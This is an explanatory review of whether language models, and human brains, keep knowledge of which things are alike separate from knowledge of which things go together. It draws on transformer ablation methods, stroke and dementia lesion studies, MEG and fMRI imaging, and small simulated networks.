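# Do language models keep taxonomic and thematic knowledge in separate components?

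## The two kinds of relation and the three possible answers

Semantic memory is general knowledge of what words mean and what things are, such as that a dog is an animal and that people walk it on a leash. Psychologists divide the relations within this knowledge into two main kinds. A taxonomic relation holds between things of the same kind that share features, such as a dog and a bear. A thematic relation holds between things that play different parts in the same event or scene, such as a dog and a leash. Neuroscientists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the brain stores these two kinds of knowledge in separate places or in one system.

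The same question arises for language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks learn mostly by predicting the next word in text, which is full of both relations. Researchers can switch off a chosen part of a network, test it, restore the part and try another, which nobody can do with a patient's brain. If switching off one part destroyed a model's knowledge of which things are alike but left intact its knowledge of which things go together, and switching off another part did the opposite, the two kinds of knowledge would be separate in a sense that experiments can measure.

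### Kinds and scenes

*Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Systems* (Mirman, Landrigan and Britt, 2017) describes taxonomic relations as based on similarity and thematic relations as based on contiguity, meaning that two things occur together in events. *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers* (Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira, 2025) adapts a grid of nine words from that review that illustrates the contrast.

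| | Animal | Food | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a dog | dog | bone | leash |
| Scenes with a horse | horse | apple | saddle |
| Scenes with a mouse | mouse | cheese | trap |

Words in the same column name things of the same kind, and words in the same row name things found in the same sort of scene. A dog and a horse both have four legs and two eyes, whether or not they are ever in the same place. A dog and a leash share few features, but people often see them together on walks.

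The grid is useful for experiments because every word in it takes part in both kinds of relation. If a person or a model does worse on dog–leash than on dog–horse, the word *dog* cannot be the reason. The nine words form 36 pairs. Nine pairs lie within a column, nine lie within a row, and the other eighteen, such as dog–saddle, lie within neither, so the same words also supply unrelated pairs for comparison. But the grid is imperfect. Bone and leash share a row only because each goes with a dog, and it is hard to think of an event that involves both. A mouse is also much less like a horse than a dog is. A serious test needs far more than nine words and some measure of how strongly each pair is related.

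People readily use both ways of grouping. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) describe a 2001 experiment in which Gregory Murphy gave people nine pictures that could be sorted into either three kinds (vehicles, professions and locations) or three scenes (travel by aeroplane, boat and car). He asked for the grouping that seemed best and most natural, and most people sorted by scene.

Taxonomic and thematic relations leave different traces in the text that a language model learns from. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues, 2020) compares the distinction with the linguists' contrast between choosing a word for a slot and combining words into a phrase. In "the dog slept by the door", a writer can replace *dog* with *horse* and still have a sensible sentence, while *leash* and *bone* tend to appear elsewhere in sentences about dogs. Taxonomic relations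 therefore show which words can replace one another, and thematic relations, as the paper points out, help a model predict the next word.

Kacmajor and colleagues call a relation thematic only if the two things occur together and play complementary roles in the situation. Some pairs are related both taxonomically and thematically. For example, a doctor and a nurse both belong to the health professions, and they do different jobs in the same operation.

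### Thematic roles and word association

Linguists use nearly the same term for the parts that phrases play in the event a sentence describes. *Thematic relations* (Williams, 2015) lists Agent, Patient, Instrument and Goal among the familiar labels for these parts, which many authors call thematic roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger". A reader has to get who punched whom from the grammar, because the two animals are equally alike in both sentences and knowing about tigers doesn't help. Denning and colleagues found that some parts of the language models they studied tracked these roles robustly. This finding concerns how a model processes a sentence and has no direct bearing on where the model stores the knowledge that dogs go with leashes.

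Word association is closer to these two relations but distinct from them. Psychologists measure it by giving people a word and recording which word comes to mind. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira list pairs that have neither relation but are associated because they form set phrases, such as "couch" and "potato" or "cottage" and "cheese". They also list pairs that people rarely or never produce in association tests even though the words are plainly related, such as "party" and "music" (thematic) or "pig" and "horse" (taxonomic).

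Even so, word associations lean heavily towards thematic relations. *Evidence for widespread thematic structure in the mental lexicon*, a network analysis of a very large body of word associations, found widespread, overlapping clusters organised by theme. An experimenter who uses associated words as thematic pairs will mostly capture thematic knowledge, but may measure the strength of the association instead. In *Dissociation of Thematic, Taxonomic, and Integrative Relations*, Jones, Estes and Golonka raised this concern about earlier experiments in which thematic pairs had produced more priming (a word speeds up the response to the next one) than taxonomic pairs. They used 180 pairs of unassociated words, such as editor–book (thematic) and article–book (taxonomic).

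Research on language models often divides relations in yet another way. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) sorts 19 subtypes of relation into four families: association, attribute, part–whole and taxonomy. The association family covers factual and functional links that are not taxonomic. This class is much wider than thematic relations such as dog–leash, so results for it apply only partly to them.

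### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use often. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream after the last layer.

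A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves. Applying the two lines again and again, from the first layer upwards, gives

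$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

so the stream at any point is the original token list $h_0$ plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This is what makes it practical to remove a part: the researcher deletes one term from the sum and lets the rest of the network run. The later terms will change too, because later layers take the altered stream as their input.

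The attention module moves information between tokens. It consists of several parallel attention heads, with 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small and 144 in the whole model. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from each position it can draw on. The head turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the residual stream. In "the dog pulled on its leash", a head at *leash* can bring in information from *dog*.

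The MLP works on each token separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the list $h$ into a much longer one, the function $\sigma$ transforms each number in the longer list nonlinearly (the original version sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ shrinks the result back to the size of the stream. The elements of the longer list are the neurons. Some studies instead use units, which are the individual numbers in a layer's output. GPT-2 Small has 768 units per layer. Below, a component means any part that a researcher can isolate and switch off, whether a whole layer, one attention head or a set of neurons.

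According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mainly route and combine information, whereas MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. MLPs are therefore a natural place to look for knowledge about dogs, but their single neurons are hard to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes neurons as densely entangled, each firing for unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space.

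Three tools recur in the evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "this word names an animal", from a model's internal activations. A sparse feature is a direction in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that represents the activations with a few active elements. Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what the model can no longer do. Only ablation shows that the model needs a component, since a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

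### Two hubs, one hub or none

Three answers from the dispute about the brain could also apply to a language model. On the dual-hub account, one brain hub serves taxonomic relations and another serves thematic relations. *Dissociations in semantic cognition*, a study of the brain's magnetic activity, reports that the proposed sites are the front of the temporal lobe for taxonomic knowledge and areas further back for thematic knowledge. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira suggest that colour and shape feed the taxonomic hub, whose internal connections complete a pattern from partial input. They suggest that action and location feed the thematic hub, whose connections link things that occur together, so that one can be used to predict the other. This arrangement splits the meaning of *dog* between the two hubs, so something must tie the halves together. They propose that the word itself does this,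 since hearing "dog" activates both.

In the hub-and-spoke account, features are spread over sense-specific regions (the spokes), and a single hub binds them together and serves all kinds of relation. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, uses a baking analogy to argue that features alone cannot make a concept. Croissants and buttered crumpets contain the same ingredients, so a cook also needs a recipe. In computational terms, the problem is that features cut across one another. Pots for pouring can be grouped by what they hold (coffee, tea, wine) or by what they are made of (glass, copper, porcelain). A network with only one layer of feature-coding units cannot form categories with such complex boundaries, but it can if it has an additional layer, the hub.

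Thematic relations seem hard to explain with a single hub. A dog shares no perceptual features with a bone, so it is unclear what would connect the two in a store that works by shared features. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira reply that things that take part in the same event share a location and a pattern of movement, which may be enough overlap. Proponents of the single hub also add a control system, which *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* describes as managing the use of knowledge to suit the context and the task. In a 2018 experiment that Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira report, Landrigan and Mirman found that people judge which of two words goes with *dog* more slowly when the previous question involved the other kind of relation. Two stores would explain the delay, but so would one store with a control system that has to change its setting.

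The third possibility is that knowledge is stored without a hub. Lambon Ralph traces this view to the nineteenth-century neurologists Wernicke and Meynert, who held that a concept is the joint activity of many sense-specific records. In their view, the taste of an apple calls up its colour, its name and the way one peels it through direct connections between the brain regions involved. Lambon Ralph rejects this view, but *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* points out that it has modern defenders.

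The hub-and-spoke account is easy to confuse with fully distributed storage, but it adds a hub on which every kind of concept depends. Lambon Ralph complains of critics who make the opposite mistake and describe his position as a hub with no spokes. Because both accounts predict widespread features, finding dog-related features throughout a language model would be consistent with hub-and-spoke. To count against it, a study would have to show that no small set of components matters for both relations.

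A language model that learns only from text has no eyes or hands, so the spokes have no literal counterpart in it, but the pattern of losses still applies. A hypothetical test could include taxonomic questions, such as whether a wolf or a car is more like a dog, and thematic questions, such as whether a bone or a car goes with a dog. In this example, guessing gives 50 per cent and the intact model scores 90 per cent on both kinds of question. The scores below are invented to illustrate each prediction.

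| How the model stores the knowledge | What the researcher removes | Taxonomic score | Thematic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialised components | component A | 55 | 88 |
| Two specialised components | component B | 87 | 56 |
| One shared hub | the hub | 57 | 58 |
| One shared hub | a small part outside the hub | 87 | 88 |
| No hub | any small part | 88 | 88 |
| No hub | a large share of the model | 70 | 71 |

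Damage to component A impairs the taxonomic task more than the thematic one, and damage to component B does the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. If both differences are large, the two kinds of knowledge are separable. Either difference alone would be weaker evidence, since one set of questions may be easier to disrupt.

Telling one hub from none is harder than it looks in the table. Damage to storage without a hub should cause small, graded losses, but partial damage to a hub also causes graded losses. Lambon Ralph notes that in semantic dementia, a disease that erodes conceptual knowledge, concepts fade gradually and do not disappear one by one. A useful test therefore compares removals of equal size, to see whether removing a particular small part harms both relations far more than removing a random one.

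Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira describe one intermediate position, a single hub in which one region has stronger connections to colour and shape and another has stronger connections to action and location. Damage at one end of such a hub would produce an uneven loss, perhaps 65 on one task and 78 on the other. If damage at the other end produced the reverse pattern, the results would look like a weak version of two hubs. Superposition can instead make independent features look like a shared hub. If taxonomic and thematic features happen to overlap on the same neurons, removing those neurons will harm both kinds of knowledge even though the model uses the features independently. Removing sparse features instead of whole neurons may avoid this, so two experiments on the same model can favour different answers because one removes neurons and the other removes features.

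## Evidence from patients and brain imaging

The single-hub account grew out of semantic dementia, a disease in which tissue wastes away in both anterior temporal lobes, the front parts of the lobes that run along the sides of the brain. *Semantic control deficits impair understanding of thematic relationships more than object identity* (Thompson, Davey and colleagues, 2017) describes how knowledge fails as the disease advances. Patients lose fine distinctions first, so a patient who can no longer tell a Dalmatian from other breeds may still recognise it as an animal. A patient who has lost a concept also tends to fail on it in every test, whether the test is about what the object is or what it goes with.

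This consistency is hard to explain if the brain keeps the two kinds of relation in separate places, because damage to one place should spare the other. Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph and Timothy Rogers developed the hub-and-spoke account, partly with network simulations, and concluded that the anterior temporal lobe is the hub. In their design the hub is not limited to taxonomic relations, since it can take in where people find an object and how they use it as well as its colour and shape.

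Evidence from semantic dementia does not rule out a second hub, however. To judge that a dog goes with a leash, a person has to know what a dog and a leash are, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that thematic tests always include this step. A patient who has lost the concept *dog* would fail the thematic question even if a thematic store elsewhere in the brain were intact. Taxonomic tests have a similar flaw, since things of the same kind, such as a dog and a sheep, almost always share some thematic associations.

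Some researchers also doubt that the anterior temporal lobe stores concepts. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* compares where patients' brains had shrunk with how well they could name things and match words to pictures. Trouble with naming was associated with shrinkage at the very tip of the temporal lobe, while trouble with matching was associated more with shrinkage further back. The paper favours the view that damage to the left anterior temporal lobe impairs naming but leaves conceptual knowledge intact. Such correlations are hard to interpret because the disease tends to damage neighbouring areas together. If this view is right, it weakens the case for a hub at the front of the lobe but does not particularly support the existence of two hubs.

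### Naming errors after stroke

Davis and Yee illustrate the dual-hub account with coffee. A taxonomic hub in the anterior temporal lobe would use shared features to identify a warm, black, fragrant liquid as coffee and to group it with tea as a beverage. A thematic hub would store the knowledge that coffee comes in a mug and help a person predict what comes next, such as adding milk and stirring it with a spoon. Davis and Yee place the thematic hub in the angular gyrus, a fold of the parietal lobe above and behind the ear. Other researchers place it in the wider surrounding area, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, or slightly lower, in the back of the temporal lobe.

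The proposed sites make anatomical sense. The anterior temporal lobe lies at the end of a chain of visual regions that identify objects by their appearance, so it is well placed to compare their features. Temporoparietal cortex responds to actions and visual motion, which matter more for events.

Most of the early evidence for the division came from mistakes in naming pictures. In *Neuroanatomical dissociation for taxonomic and thematic knowledge in the human brain*, Schwartz, Kimberg and colleagues (2011) collected such mistakes from 86 people whose strokes had left them with aphasia, an impairment of language. They counted "pear" for a picture of an apple as a taxonomic error and "worm" as a thematic one. The participants made far more taxonomic errors than thematic ones. The two error rates were also positively correlated to some extent, so the researchers removed the variation they shared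 and analysed what was left.

They then located the damage behind each type of error with voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping. For each voxel, a small cube in a brain scan, this method compares the scores of people who have damage there with the scores of people who don't (Piai, *Lesion-symptom mapping*). Taxonomic errors were linked to damage in the left anterior temporal lobe, and thematic errors to damage in the left temporoparietal junction. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that the two regions play different roles in semantic memory, one taxonomic and the other thematic.

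This apparent double dissociation is hard to interpret because the researchers measured kinds of mistake, and it is not clear what we can infer from a mistake about how knowledge is stored. Someone who calls an apple "pear" may have lost the features that tell the two apart, which would point to damaged taxonomic knowledge. But someone who calls a dog "leash" evidently still knows that dogs and leashes go together, so the same reasoning does not work for thematic knowledge. Catarina Teige and colleagues make this point in *Dissociations in semantic cognition* and suggest that a thematic error may show intact knowledge combined with difficulty in picking the answer that the task requires.

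*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Riccardi, Blackett and colleagues, 2024), a later study with a similar number of patients, found a different pattern. Among 79 people with aphasia after a stroke, damage to the middle and front of the left temporal lobe was associated with a greater proportion of *thematic* errors. An analysis of the white-matter connections between regions gave the same result. Participants also named pictures during a brain scan. Those with more activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, or less in the angular gyrus on both sides, made a greater proportion of taxonomic errors on a separate naming test.

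Riccardi and colleagues present their finding as novel evidence that links anterior temporal damage especially to thematic errors, which contradicts the 2011 map. The finding could still fit the idea of two hubs. If people's errors come from the knowledge they still have, a working anterior temporal lobe that supplies taxonomic neighbours would produce taxonomic errors, and damage there would leave mostly thematic ones. An underactive angular gyrus would supply fewer thematic candidates and so raise the taxonomic share of errors. On this reading, the 2024 results fit two hubs in the same places as before, and the 2011 results need explaining. Two nearly opposite maps can therefore support the same theory, depending on whether errors reflect lost or surviving knowledge. Until researchers settle that question, naming errors are weak evidence about where the brain stores either relation.

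Stroke studies also leave some parts of the brain largely untested. *Brain Areas Critical for Picture Naming*, a meta-analysis of lesion–symptom mapping, notes that every disease tends to damage some areas more than others, and that for stroke this bias comes from the layout of the blood vessels. The underside of the anterior temporal lobe, where hub-and-spoke researchers place the centre of their hub, receives blood from two sources, and strokes rarely destroy it. Maps drawn from stroke patients therefore provide little evidence about that area. Semantic dementia does damage it, but patients with semantic dementia differ from stroke patients in so many other ways that comparing the two groups is not a controlled experiment.

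### Loss of knowledge or loss of control

Proponents of the single hub add a control system to it, and they attribute the thematic difficulties that follow damage further back in the brain to this system. In their theory, controlled semantic cognition, the system includes the left inferior frontal gyrus, low in the frontal lobe, and the posterior middle temporal gyrus, towards the back of the temporal lobe. The posterior middle temporal gyrus lies in or next to the area that others propose as a thematic hub, so the two theories differ on what the same tissue does.

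Thompson and colleagues use the example of a lamp to explain why thematic knowledge might need more control. People usually associate a lamp with reading, so they have to set that association aside to connect a lamp with a bicycle. A lamp's bright light, however, is relevant nearly every time someone judges what kind of thing it is. Damage to the control system could therefore harm thematic judgements more than taxonomic ones, even if the store of knowledge were intact.

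Stroke patients with semantic aphasia fit this description. They have trouble with meaning in both words and pictures, and typically have damage in frontal or temporoparietal areas. When asked which word means the same as *piece*, some choose *cake* over *slice* because they can't suppress the strong association. *Effects of Competition on Left Prefrontal and Temporal Cortex During Conceptual Comparison* contrasts them with patients who have semantic dementia. Shown a picture of a camel, a patient with semantic dementia may say "horse" or "animal", and has trouble with the same concepts across tasks. A patient with semantic aphasia may say "pyramids" but manage the same concept in another task, and is helped disproportionately by a hint about how the word sounds. Such a hint could hardly restore lost knowledge, so patients with semantic aphasia seem to have the knowledge but struggle to retrieve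 it.

Both groups nevertheless do badly on direct tests of both relations. *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity* attributes this to damage in different parts of one general network that codes both. It acknowledges that a shared network does not easily explain why patients with semantic aphasia make both associative and categorical errors while patients with semantic dementia almost never make associative ones. One possible explanation is that a person needs a fairly detailed idea of a camel to come up with "pyramids". Someone who remembers a camel only vaguely, as a large animal, can only come up with other animals.

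Thompson and colleagues tested the control explanation on 11 people with semantic aphasia and 10 healthy people of similar age. Each trial showed a photograph and three words, and the participant chose the word that matched the picture. In the identity task, the right word named the object, either broadly (*animal* for a dog) or specifically (*Dalmatian*). In the thematic task, it named something associated with the object, either strongly (*bone*) or weakly (*beach*). The researchers reasoned that if the patients had lost a store of thematic knowledge, they should do badly on strong and weak associations alike. If they lacked control, they should do worst on weak associations, because finding them means ignoring stronger ones.

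| Task | Healthy people, % correct | Patients, % correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, broad label | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| Identity, specific name | 98 | 89 | 9 |
| Thematic, strong association | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Thematic, weak association | 96 | 76 | 20 |

The patients did worse on everything, and their deficit was by far the largest for weak associations. For strong associations, it was about the same as for specific names. A patient who had lost the thematic store should find it clearly harder to match a dog with a bone than with *Dalmatian*. The pattern fits a loss of control better, although a partly damaged store might also lose its weaker links first.

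Healthy people also found the thematic task harder, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 70 of the 116 items in each task, chosen so that the two sets were equally hard for healthy people. The patients still did worse on the thematic items. Thompson and colleagues suggest that these items needed more flexible retrieval, but a proponent of a thematic hub could interpret the same result as evidence of damaged thematic knowledge.

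The second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, had young, healthy volunteers do the same tasks while listening to a stream of numbers. In the easy version they repeated each number. In the demanding version they said the previous number, which took up much of their capacity for control, and they showed the same pattern of difficulty as the patients. The volunteers' thematic knowledge was surely still intact, so a shortage of control is enough to produce the pattern. That doesn't prove it was the cause in the patients, whose strokes may have damaged more than one thing.

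The identity task also differs from a test of taxonomic relations as psychologists usually define them. Matching a picture of a dog with *Dalmatian* or *animal* requires knowing what the dog is, whereas a taxonomic relation links two things, such as a dog and a bear. Judging that a dog and a bear are alike may take more control than naming either, because the person has to pick out the features that matter. The experiment shows that finding what goes with an object takes more control than identifying it, but it doesn't show that thematic relations take more control than taxonomic ones. Recent imaging suggests that the opposite is sometimes true.

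### A direct test of both accounts

Brain damage shows which regions a person needs. Imaging shows only which regions are active, and a region can respond strongly to thematic questions without being needed to answer them. Researchers still use imaging because they can design the comparison in advance, test healthy people, and look at places where strokes seldom occur. They can also use magnetic stimulation through the skull to briefly disrupt a chosen region in a healthy person and test whether that region is needed. Teige and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating either the posterior middle temporal gyrus or the inferior frontal gyrus disrupted weak associations but not strong ones. This suggests that people need both regions for controlled retrieval, but it doesn't show whether the posterior middle temporal gyrus also stores knowledge.

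Teige and colleagues designed an experiment to test the two accounts against each other. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active brain cells from outside the head and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. Nineteen people read pairs of words, one word at a time, and judged whether the two were related. The pairs were taxonomic (mole–cat), weakly thematic (cushion–cat) or strongly thematic. The same 95 words came second in all three conditions, so their look or frequency could not explain any difference between conditions.

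A separate group had rated how easy it was to see the connection in each pair, on a scale from 1 to 7. The taxonomic and weak thematic pairs scored almost the same (4.51 and 4.52), while the strong thematic pairs scored 6.33. The researchers also scored each pair with word2vec, a program that learns from text to place words with similar contexts close together. On this measure, the taxonomic pairs matched the strong thematic pairs (0.324 and 0.327), and the weak thematic pairs scored lower (0.242). Because difficulty and overall closeness in meaning varied separately, the researchers could test which of them the brain's responses followed.

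They concentrated on two places in the left temporal lobe, one at the front and one at the back.

| Comparison | Front of the temporal lobe | Back of the temporal lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic and weak thematic pairs (equally hard) | stronger for taxonomic | stronger for thematic |
| Taxonomic and strong thematic pairs (taxonomic harder) | briefly stronger for taxonomic | first stronger for thematic, later for taxonomic |
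| Strong and weak thematic pairs (weak harder) | stronger for strong pairs | stronger for weak pairs |

Proponents of two hubs predict the first row, and proponents of controlled semantic cognition predict the last. A purely taxonomic hub should not respond more to a strong thematic association than to a weak one, but the front site did so from about 200 milliseconds after the second word appeared. Its main response was larger in both comparisons where word2vec scores differed, whether shared features or a shared scene made the words close. A single store for all kinds of relation might behave this way.

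The back site seems to have had two roles. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, it responded more to weak associations than to strong ones, and more to taxonomic pairs than to the easier strong thematic pairs, which suggests a role in control whatever the relation. Earlier, between about 250 and 400 milliseconds, it responded more to thematic pairs than to taxonomic ones. Extra effort cannot explain this, because it held even for the easier strong thematic pairs. The early thematic effect is somewhat more convincing because the control account does not predict it, and Elizabeth Jefferies, who co-authored both this study and the 2017 patient study, did much to develop that account.

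The evidence for a taxonomic hub at the front is less secure. Difficulty or word2vec scores could explain every response there except one, which came within 75 milliseconds of the second word, when a reader has barely begun to process it. Teige and colleagues note that readers would still have been processing the first word. The first words differed between conditions, so the effect may reflect those words rather than the relation between the two. The site was also on the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, which responds more to speech and sound, while the centre of the proposed hub is lower down.

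### Imaging results from 2025 and 2026

Thye, Hoffman and Mirman (2025), in *Neural correlates of social and thematic semantics in autistic and non-autistic adults*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. It locates activity more precisely than MEG but follows it far more slowly. Hoffman had worked on the 2017 patient study and Mirman on the 2011 study of naming errors, so the team drew on both traditions. They scanned 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults who judged whether pairs of words were related. The taxonomic and thematic pairs were all nouns and did not differ in length, frequency, concreteness or closeness in meaning. Ordinary scans often lose the signal from the underside of the temporal lobe, so the researchers used a method that preserves it.

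The two groups' brain responses did not differ, so Thye and colleagues analysed all 48 people together. Thematic pairs produced more activity than taxonomic pairs in the angular gyrus and in an area at the back of the left middle temporal gyrus. The researchers also divided the anterior temporal lobe on each side into four subregions and found no difference between the two kinds of pair in any of them. They regard this as only partial support for the dual-hub account, because they found the specialised region it predicts for thematic relations but not the one it predicts for taxonomic relations. The result fits equally well with a single hub that serves both relations, plus an additional region for events. The study could have missed a small taxonomic effect, since the researchers calculate that a sample of 48 would reliably detect only effects of 0.41 standard deviations or more.

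Even within the angular gyrus, responses differed by subregion. A lower subregion on both sides of the brain responded more to thematic pairs, but a higher subregion on the left responded more to taxonomic pairs. Studies that average over the whole gyrus or sample different parts of it could easily disagree. In the whole-brain analysis, part of the lower area also responded more to words about social matters than to other abstract words. Researchers have also linked the angular gyrus to memories of one's own life and to attention. Thye and colleagues think it may help people build a mental model of a situation, which would make it useful for thematic relations without being devoted to storing them.

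The results also complicate the argument from control. Taxonomic pairs produced more activity than thematic pairs in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the best-established part of the control system. Thye and colleagues suggest that people had to select the features that made two things alike, whereas thematic links came to mind more freely. Participants answered thematic questions about 90 milliseconds faster, a difference just short of statistical significance, so the taxonomic pairs may have been slightly harder, although the analysis adjusted for reaction time. At the least, the finding means that thematic relations do not always demand more control, and researchers who attribute thematic deficits to impaired control have to specify which associations they mean.

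*Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a brain-wave experiment that supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't show where in the brain the processing happens. In the experiment, 19 students saw a brand name followed by a string of letters and decided whether the letters formed a real word. After *Boeing*, the word could be taxonomically related to the brand's main product (*helicopter*), thematically related to it (*suitcase*) or unrelated (*shirt*). The students responded about equally fast to both kinds of related word (573 and 570 milliseconds) and more slowly to unrelated words (594 milliseconds).

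The N400 is a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity that is usually smaller when a word is easier to fit into its context. In Xiao and colleagues' study, it was smaller for thematic words than for unrelated ones, while taxonomic words did not differ reliably from unrelated ones. A direct comparison between thematic and taxonomic words showed no significant difference, so these results do not show that the brain treats the two relations differently at this stage. A significant difference between them appeared later, between 400 and 550 milliseconds, when a negative shift over the front of the head was smaller for thematic words. The researchers interpret this as easier integration of things that belong to the same scene.

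The researchers do not claim that different brain regions produced the two responses, which scalp recordings could not easily show. Their materials also mixed the two relations. On a scale from 1 to 7, other students rated the taxonomic products 5.00 for taxonomic similarity but also 4.32 for thematic similarity, and the thematic products had nearly as much taxonomic similarity. The different timing is compatible with either two stores or one store that people search in two ways.

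### The state of the dispute

Because of this evidence, both sides have moved away from the simplest versions of their theories. A strictly taxonomic anterior temporal lobe is hard to reconcile with semantic dementia, with the response to strong thematic associations in the MEG study, or with the equal activity that Thye and colleagues found in that region. The claim that posterior regions only control retrieval is hard to reconcile with the early thematic response in the MEG study, or with a thematic effect in the angular gyrus when the taxonomic pairs were, if anything, harder. The best fit at present is probably a shared hub in the anterior temporal lobe with some thematic specialisation further back. But the evidence for that specialisation comes mainly from imaging. Lesion studies could show whether people need those posterior regions for thematic knowledge, but researchers disagree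 about what the patients' errors mean.

A more decisive lesion study would test understanding instead of counting naming errors. It would use pairs such as dog–bear and dog–leash, matched for difficulty in healthy people, and test patients who can still identify every object. If damage near the angular gyrus destroyed even strong thematic associations, and neither hints nor easier choices restored them, the control account could not easily explain the loss. Supporting the dual-hub account would also require the reverse case, a patient who can say what goes with a dog but not what is similar to one. Such patients may be very rare, because disease and blood supply determine where damage occurs.

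## Evidence from small networks built to model semantic memory

Some psychologists test theories of semantic memory by building small simulated networks, because they can control both how a network is designed and how it is damaged. They train the network on concepts and then damage it. A theory gains support if its network behaves like a healthy person before the damage and like a patient with brain damage afterward.

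These networks consist of units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training usually starts from random strengths. A procedure called back-propagation then repeatedly calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's errors and adjusts it slightly. Language models learn by the same procedure on a far larger scale.

The hub-and-spoke account draws heavily on a small network that Timothy Rogers and colleagues published in 2004. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) describes how the network learned the names, verbal descriptions and visual properties of 48 objects. All of it passed through a single hub layer, so the network could get from the name *dog* to a dog's appearance only through the hub. As Rogers and colleagues removed more of the hub's connections, the network lost every type of knowledge together, much as patients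 with semantic dementia do. A single hub can therefore produce that pattern, but other designs might do so as well or better.

### Seven designs with equal resources

A system that stores concepts has to keep each concept the same from one situation to the next, but it also has to fit behaviour to the task, and these demands conflict. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026), in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, illustrate this with fruit. A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange. To treat the pear and the orange as the same kind of thing, the system has to combine shape with taste, smell and touch into one concept. But someone sorting objects by shape should put the pear with the light bulb.

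Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, compared how well seven network designs meet both demands. They invented 16 concepts, each with 12 features in each of three artificial senses, which might stand for words, images and actions. The strongest pattern within any one sense was misleading, as shape is for the pear. The real groupings appeared only across all three senses together.

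Each network received a concept's features for one of three senses. In one version of the task, it had to produce the features for all three. In the other, three control units signalled which senses were relevant, and the network had to produce the features for those senses and keep the other features inactive.

Every design had 60 hidden units (units between input and output) and 3,132 adjustable connections, so only the wiring differed. Three designs were shallow. One linked the senses directly without a hub, one had a separate hub for each pair of senses, and one had a single hub for all three senses. The other four were deeper, with 42 units in an outer layer and 18 in a single hub beyond it. One of these had only the outer layer and the deep hub. The other three added hubs for pairs of senses, a few shortcuts from the senses to the deep hub, or both.

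All the networks trained until they produced the right features, so the researchers could not rank them by accuracy. They asked instead how well the hidden units had captured the real groupings. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$, they calculated the true similarity $S^{*}_{ij}$ from the full lists of features, and the similarity $S^{(r)}_{ij}$ of the activity that the two items produced in each region $r$ of hidden units. A network's score was the correlation between the two in its best region:

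$$\text{score} = \max_r \; \text{corr}\left(S^{(r)}_{ij},\, S^{*}_{ij}\right)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the effect of each design change, taken as the midpoint of the confidence interval that Jackson and colleagues report.

| Change in design | Effect when all features are required | Effect when only relevant features are required |
|---|---|---|
| hubs for pairs of senses replace direct links | +0.20 | +0.07 |
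| a single hub replaces hubs for pairs | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| the single hub moves to a deeper layer | no reliable change | +0.14 |
| the deep hub gains sparse shortcuts | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| the deep hub gains hubs for pairs of senses | −0.18 | −0.37 |

The single deep hub with shortcuts was the best design under both versions of the task. Jackson and colleagues explain its success by what they call the convergence principle: a network learns structure that the senses share only if information from all of them passes through the same units and connections. Adding hubs for pairs of senses did so much harm because they let the network bypass the main hub. When a network can get from words to images through a hub that serves only those two, training puts little pressure on it to use the route that all the senses share.

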